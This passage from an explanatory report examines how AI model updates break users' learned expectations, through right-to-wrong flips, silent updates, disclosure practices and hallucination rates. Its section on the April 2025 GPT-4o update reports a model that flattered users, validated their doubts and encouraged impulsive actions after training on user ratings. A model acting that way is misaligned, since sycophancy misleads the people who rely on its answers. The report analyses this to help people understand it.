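*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) examines the same problem in language models. It calls a case that goes from right to wrong a negative flip, and counts these flips as a share of all cases. In the hospital example, that share is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The table shows four updates from the paper, with compatibility scores calculated from its figures. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most likely continuation of a passage, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. All the models are now far out of date.

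| Update | Test | Accuracy, old | Accuracy, new | Right-to-wrong flips | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 0.86 |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 0.96 |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | GSM8K | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | GSM8K | 3.4% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 0.41 |

On HellaSwag, Llama 2 was barely more accurate than Llama 1 but got one in seven of the questions Llama 1 had answered correctly wrong. The update from Phi 1 has the fewest flips from right to wrong in the table and the lowest score, because Phi 1 solved so few maths problems. This low score means little, since no sensible user would have relied on Phi 1 for maths.

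Echterhoff and colleagues reduce flips with a compatibility adapter, a small set of extra weights for the new model. During training, the adapted model predicts a text piece by piece, and it learns to match the new model where its predictions are right and the old model where they are wrong. They argue that if the model is going to make a mistake anyway, it should be one users already know how to handle.

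In the Llama update, the adapter cut flips on HellaSwag from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combined the knowledge of both models, so compatibility need not reduce accuracy. But in the update from Phi 1, matching a very weak model lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 30% to 27% and hardly changed the number of flips.

Updates to more recent models still turn some right answers into wrong ones. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested five updates to small open models. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the new versions got 25% to 29% of the questions wrong that the old ones had answered correctly, even though one update raised accuracy by 14 points. Some of the old models' right answers were probably lucky guesses, since those models answered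 less than half of the questions correctly. On GSM8K, the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 lost only 2.6% of the old version's right answers.

Language models' answers can also vary from one run to the next, so some flips would have happened without an update. To account for this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three OpenAI models the same 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. The table shows the results for the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

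| Test | Change in average accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Olympiad maths | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |

The next update, to GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the average for knowledge but lowered the other two. Nearly all of the 3.9-point drop in instruction following disappeared when the scoring allowed small differences in format. A program that needs an exact format would fail on answers with these differences, while a person reading them might see nothing wrong.

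These shares are probably higher than in everyday use, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models often succeeded on some runs and failed on others. They left out several popular tests on which the models got most questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Their results also show that a single run is weak evidence of a change. When they compared one randomly chosen answer per question from each model, they found 175 right-to-wrong flips across all their comparisons. Only 87 were on questions where performance had reliably worsened, and the method missed another 115 such questions.

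### Which flips matter to users

None of these language model studies tested users, and a flip doesn't necessarily disrupt a user's mental model. Few people know which individual questions a chatbot gets right. If they know anything about its limits, it's probably which subjects it is good or poor at. Flips scattered across subjects leave that mental model about as accurate as before, and a user who couldn't predict the old errors loses nothing when the errors change.

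Changes in accuracy across a whole subject are more serious. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions and found that Llama 3.1 was worse at physics than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 was worse at law than Qwen 2.5, although both newer models were better on average. On the 57 medical questions in Xu and Wu's knowledge test, average accuracy fell from 71.3% with GPT-5.4 to 68.1% with GPT-5.5, then rose to 74.4% with Sol.

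The old model's confidence also matters. In Sheng and Lu's multiple-choice tests, the questions that the old model got right and the update got wrong tended to be those the old model had been least confident about. A user who already checked doubtful answers would have caught many of the new errors. But on one of the two sets of programming problems, the old model's confidence predicted which solutions the update would break only slightly better than chance.

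The same update can help one user and harm another who words requests differently. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how well models grade the relevance of a passage to a search. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, agreement with human grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions. Agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under another set, which broke the task into questions.

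### When compatibility is worth lost accuracy

Suppose the developer of the hospital system could offer a different update, which is wrong about 30 patients instead of 20. All 30 are among the 50 that the old version got wrong, so this update's compatibility score is 1. The table shows how many wrong decisions each kind of doctor would make per 1,000 patients.

| Doctor | Update with 20 new errors | Update with 30 familiar errors |
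|---|---|---|
| Knows the old errors | 20 | 0 |
| Accepts every answer | 20 | 30 |

If more than a third of the doctors know the old errors, the less accurate update leads to fewer wrong decisions overall. If fewer do, the developer should choose the more accurate one.

The advantage of the compatible update lasts only until the doctors learn the new errors. After that, a doctor makes no wrong decisions with either version, but she has to decide 30 cases herself with the compatible version and only 20 with the other. Compatibility therefore matters most when relearning is slow or mistakes are serious. A doctor may wait up to 30 days to find out whether a patient has returned, so she could accept many new errors before seeing the first result. Frequent updates make the problem worse, because users may have to start relearning before they have learned the previous version's errors.

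By this reasoning, compatibility matters more for a specialist who has used one narrow system for years than for most chatbot users. They seldom know the error boundary well enough to lose much when it moves, and they benefit directly from greater accuracy. A company that has built its checks around a model's known weaknesses is in much the same position as the doctor.

A developer could also release the more accurate version and retrain its users. Bansal and colleagues doubt that this is always practical, because updates may be frequent and large, and developers often can't summarise the changes in a way people understand. A more compatible update would at least leave users with less to relearn.

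Another option is to keep the old model for risky cases. Sheng and Lu tried sending it the 10% of questions whose answers were most likely to flip. In three trials, this clearly improved accuracy once, by 1.8 points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems. In the other two, it made no difference or did slight harm, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right. *Beyond Learning* (2026) investigates whether transplanting parts of a model can restore lost abilities without retraining.

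Hatherley raises two further difficulties. Hospitals often update a system because their patients or records have changed, and a more compatible update may improve performance less under the new conditions. Calculating the score also requires knowing the right answers. Doctors have no universally agreed definition of sepsis or test for it, so when a new version changes a diagnosis, the developer may be unable to tell whether it has made a new error or corrected an old one.

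## Updates to chatbots in public use and what users are told

Users of a public chatbot may not know when it has changed, because the provider can update the system on its own computers without changing the name. A hospital, by contrast, knows when it has installed a new version of a diagnostic program. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that makes a real difference to how the system responds to users and that the provider has not publicly disclosed.

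### What can change behind the name

A provider can update a chatbot by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It can train them further or compress them so that the model runs more cheaply. The provider can also change the system instructions (text it adds to every conversation), the filters for unsafe requests, the search tool or the limit on how long the chatbot may reason. Any of these other changes can move the error boundary even if the weights stay the same.

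OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain several examples of such updates. In January 2026, new system instructions made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. On 10 January, the company also shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning on two settings, and accidentally shortened it on a third, Extended. It restored Extended on 4 February, so for 25 days people who had chosen extra reasoning for their hardest questions got less of it than before. The notes mention the mistake only in the 4 February entry.

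Many chatbots now consist of several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that sends each request to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models. Smaller models take over once a user reaches a usage limit. Suppose the fast model is right on 70% of one kind of tax question and the slower one on 95%. If the router sends half of these questions to each, the chatbot is right 82.5% of the time. If a retrained router sends only a fifth of them to the slower model, accuracy falls to 75%, although neither model has changed.

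One name can also cover different models for different people. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the version of GPT-6 that ChatGPT introduced in October 2026 is GPT-6 Sol on Plus and more expensive plans, and GPT-6 Luna on the Free and Go plans. A Plus subscriber's advice about what GPT-6 gets wrong may therefore not apply to a friend on the Free plan.

### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on how well they disclose changes. Their scorecard has 29 questions and a maximum of 37 points. The average was 16.4 points, or 44%, and totals ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

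| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed version that customers can keep using | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which version each general name points to | 2 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which dated version its chatbot is running | 0 of 7 |

A provider can move a general name to a newer model. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", for instance, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. The first three rows matter mainly to programmers, who can choose a model by name. The last row is the important one for chatbot users, and it leaves out two companies that have no comparable chatbot.

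Most of the nine companies publish detailed safety tests, but outsiders have to trust the company that the model answering them is the one it tested. Verifying this is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so customers can check that they are still using the version they tested. Outsiders could also look for changes by testing models repeatedly, but the terms of six of the nine companies restrict such testing or could discourage it.

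One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not score independently, so another rater might have reached somewhat different totals. The zeros are probably more reliable, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. The scorecard measures what companies disclose, so a low score isn't evidence that a company makes many silent updates.

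### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and staff changed the system instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

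OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

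In a note about the update published on 25 April, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science and maths and "subtle changes to the way it responds". The note gave no indication that the model had become more agreeable. The company later admitted that it had not proactively announced the update and that its notes contained too little information.

A more agreeable model is a particular problem for users who take agreement as a sign that an answer is right. Suppose a user is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a model is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. When the two agree, they are right 97% of the time (0.72 / 0.74). If an update makes the model agree with everything the user believes, their shared answer is right only 80% of the time, the same as the user alone. Few updates would be this extreme, but any shift towards agreeing with the user makes agreement weaker evidence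 that an answer is right.

### The move to GPT-5

OpenAI announced the move to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 but gave ChatGPT users no time to adjust. According to the company's notice, quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), GPT-4o, o3 and several other models disappeared from each account as it received GPT-5, and old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Programmers could still use the old models through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software connect to its models.

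Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that some of the anger was about the new router. The router also broke down for part of the first day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering. First impressions of GPT-5 formed that day partly reflected a fault that OpenAI soon fixed.

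By 12 August GPT-4o was available again to all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving 15 days' notice.

### Complaints as evidence

Online complaints are the most visible sign of how people react to such changes. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. They took the posts that mentioned only one AI model, used a language model to label each as positive, neutral or negative, and compared the periods before and after each release. The table shows three of the largest shifts, in percentage points.

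| Release | Change in positive posts | Change in negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

After the GPT-5 release, more people complained about losing features and about a forced upgrade, and some reported that their ways of writing or coding with ChatGPT no longer worked. Those reports could mean that users' mental models no longer fit the system, or just that GPT-5 was worse at those tasks. DeepSeek R1 had the most negative reception of all, but largely because so many new users ran into errors and outages, so those complaints are weak evidence about the quality of its answers.

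In *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, Munira and Manikonda (2026) matched 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character AI, a social chatbot app, to the version available when each person wrote. The average rating typically changed by about 0.3 stars from one version to the next. Common phrases in negative reviews included "bring back old C.AI" and "worse every update". But reviewers also complained about advertisements, content filters and trouble logging in. An app's version number also doesn't identify the model behind it, which a company can change without updating the app.

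Both studies cover only people who chose to post, and neither tested what those people knew. Users may dislike a new version even if they know where it fails, and they won't complain about new errors they haven't noticed. The users who tried the flattering GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it.

Users can also sincerely report a decline that is due to chance. If a model is right 80% of the time both before and after an update, and each user asks it ten questions before and ten after, about one user in five will get at least two fewer right answers after the update. A better study would ask the same people to predict the system's successes and failures before and after an update.

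### How readily models guess

Users may also need to relearn whether getting an answer from a chatbot suggests that the answer is reliable, since models differ greatly in how often they guess when they lack the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" considers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those that the model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer.

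Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that this rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the later GPT-6 Astra. The table adds figures from the firm's October report on Gemini 4 and its November report on GPT-6.2 Astra. The last column shows how much a user could trust the answers each model gives if every model knew the right answer to 60% of the questions. It is calculated as

share of given answers that are right = *a* / (*a* + *h* × (1 − *a*))

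where *a* is accuracy, here 0.6, and *h* is the hallucination rate.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Given answers that are right, at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 62% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 97% |

A user of Gemini 4 Argon could reasonably learn that when it answers a factual question, it is nearly always right. A user who then switched to GPT-6.2 Astra with the same expectation would accept many more wrong answers. The last column shows only how much the tendency to guess can matter, because the models' real accuracies differ and chatbots that search the web may guess less often.

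The reasoning effort setting may also matter. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% was measured at high effort, while Artificial Analysis's current rankings list it at 4% at medium effort. The test may have changed between the two measurements. But if more reasoning does lead a model to guess more, a provider could change how far users can trust the model's answers just by adjusting how long the model reasons.

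### Showing users what changed

In an October 2025 experiment, *Assessing Policy Updates* tested whether demonstrations help people judge an update. The 280 participants watched a simple AI agent move around a grid, where it gained or lost points for picking up coloured balls and lost points for entering lava. They corrected its moves, and a program then offered the ready-made agent that best matched their corrections. They did this five times, knowing that the new agent might be worse.

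One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw the agents on the grid where they had made their corrections, some on a random grid, and some on the grid where the agents' scores differed most.

When the new agent was worse on average across 18 grids, people who saw the grid with the biggest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the familiar grid. The latter group could see whether their corrections had worked on that grid, but not what had gone wrong on other grids. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations.

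This method would be hard to apply to a chatbot. The researchers could find the most revealing grid because they had a score for every one, but a chatbot's developer has no such score for most requests. Showing the biggest difference can also mislead, since an update that helps with most requests may do great harm on one. And participants only had to choose the better agent, whereas users who have accepted an update need to know where the chatbot will fail.

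### Notices and release notes

A notice that the model has changed is much easier to provide. It gives users a reason to start checking answers again, but it doesn't show them which ones to check. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites an earlier experiment in which telling people about an update helped repair their trust after an AI had failed. Repairing trust benefits users only if the new version deserves more of it.

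Release notes could list new kinds of failure. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to explain known limitations even for incremental changes. It did this in a June 2025 note about voice mode, warning of unexpected changes in tone and occasional sounds resembling adverts or background music. But its model notes for four updates to its Instant models between February and May 2026 list improvements and the removal of one feature, and no new errors.

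Even an improvement may require users to relearn something. According to its note, one of these updates, to GPT-5.3 Instant, would lead to fewer unnecessary caveats. A user who had learned to double-check answers that came with caveats would need to know whether the model still added caveats to doubtful answers.

Companies may not know what to put in such a list. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how GPT-4o's responses had changed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. Companies could start by testing models subject by subject. Xu and Wu's results, for example, would have supported a warning that GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 on their medical questions. Users would still have to recognise which of their requests a warning covered, a problem that also arose with lessons about an AI's weaknesses.

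Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to run a new evaluation after a large change in measured abilities and to update documentation when answers to a fixed set of prompts drift. Providers would also have to log any change to a component, such as a filter, the router or the amount of computation, within a set time. The logging rule would have covered the accidental cut in GPT-5.2's thinking time. A full log would probably be more useful to auditors and business customers than to someone who uses a chatbot for recipes.

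### Keeping the old version

The surest way to keep a user's mental model from going out of date is not to change the system. Programmers can often request a fixed version of an AI model and use it until the provider retires it, but they miss any improvements in the meantime and then have to relearn everything at once. Keeping the AI model the same also doesn't keep the rest of the system the same. Microsoft's Azure, for example, filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two services.

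Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend keeping established models available during a transition where possible. In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days before retiring o3, although only paying users had access to either model.

While both versions are available, users can send them the same request, and if the answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. In the hospital example, the old version was wrong about 50 patients in 1,000, and the new one was wrong about 20 different patients. The two versions would disagree about those 70 patients, so the doctor could find all 20 new errors by checking 70 cases instead of 1,000, even if nobody told her where to look.

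If an update introduces new errors into 2% of answers, a user has to compare the old and new versions' answers to about 150 requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which takes 30 days at five a day. A provider could make the comparison instead by running both versions on the user's past requests, with permission, and showing the user where the answers differ. With a language model, the provider would have to run each request several times, as Xu and Wu did.
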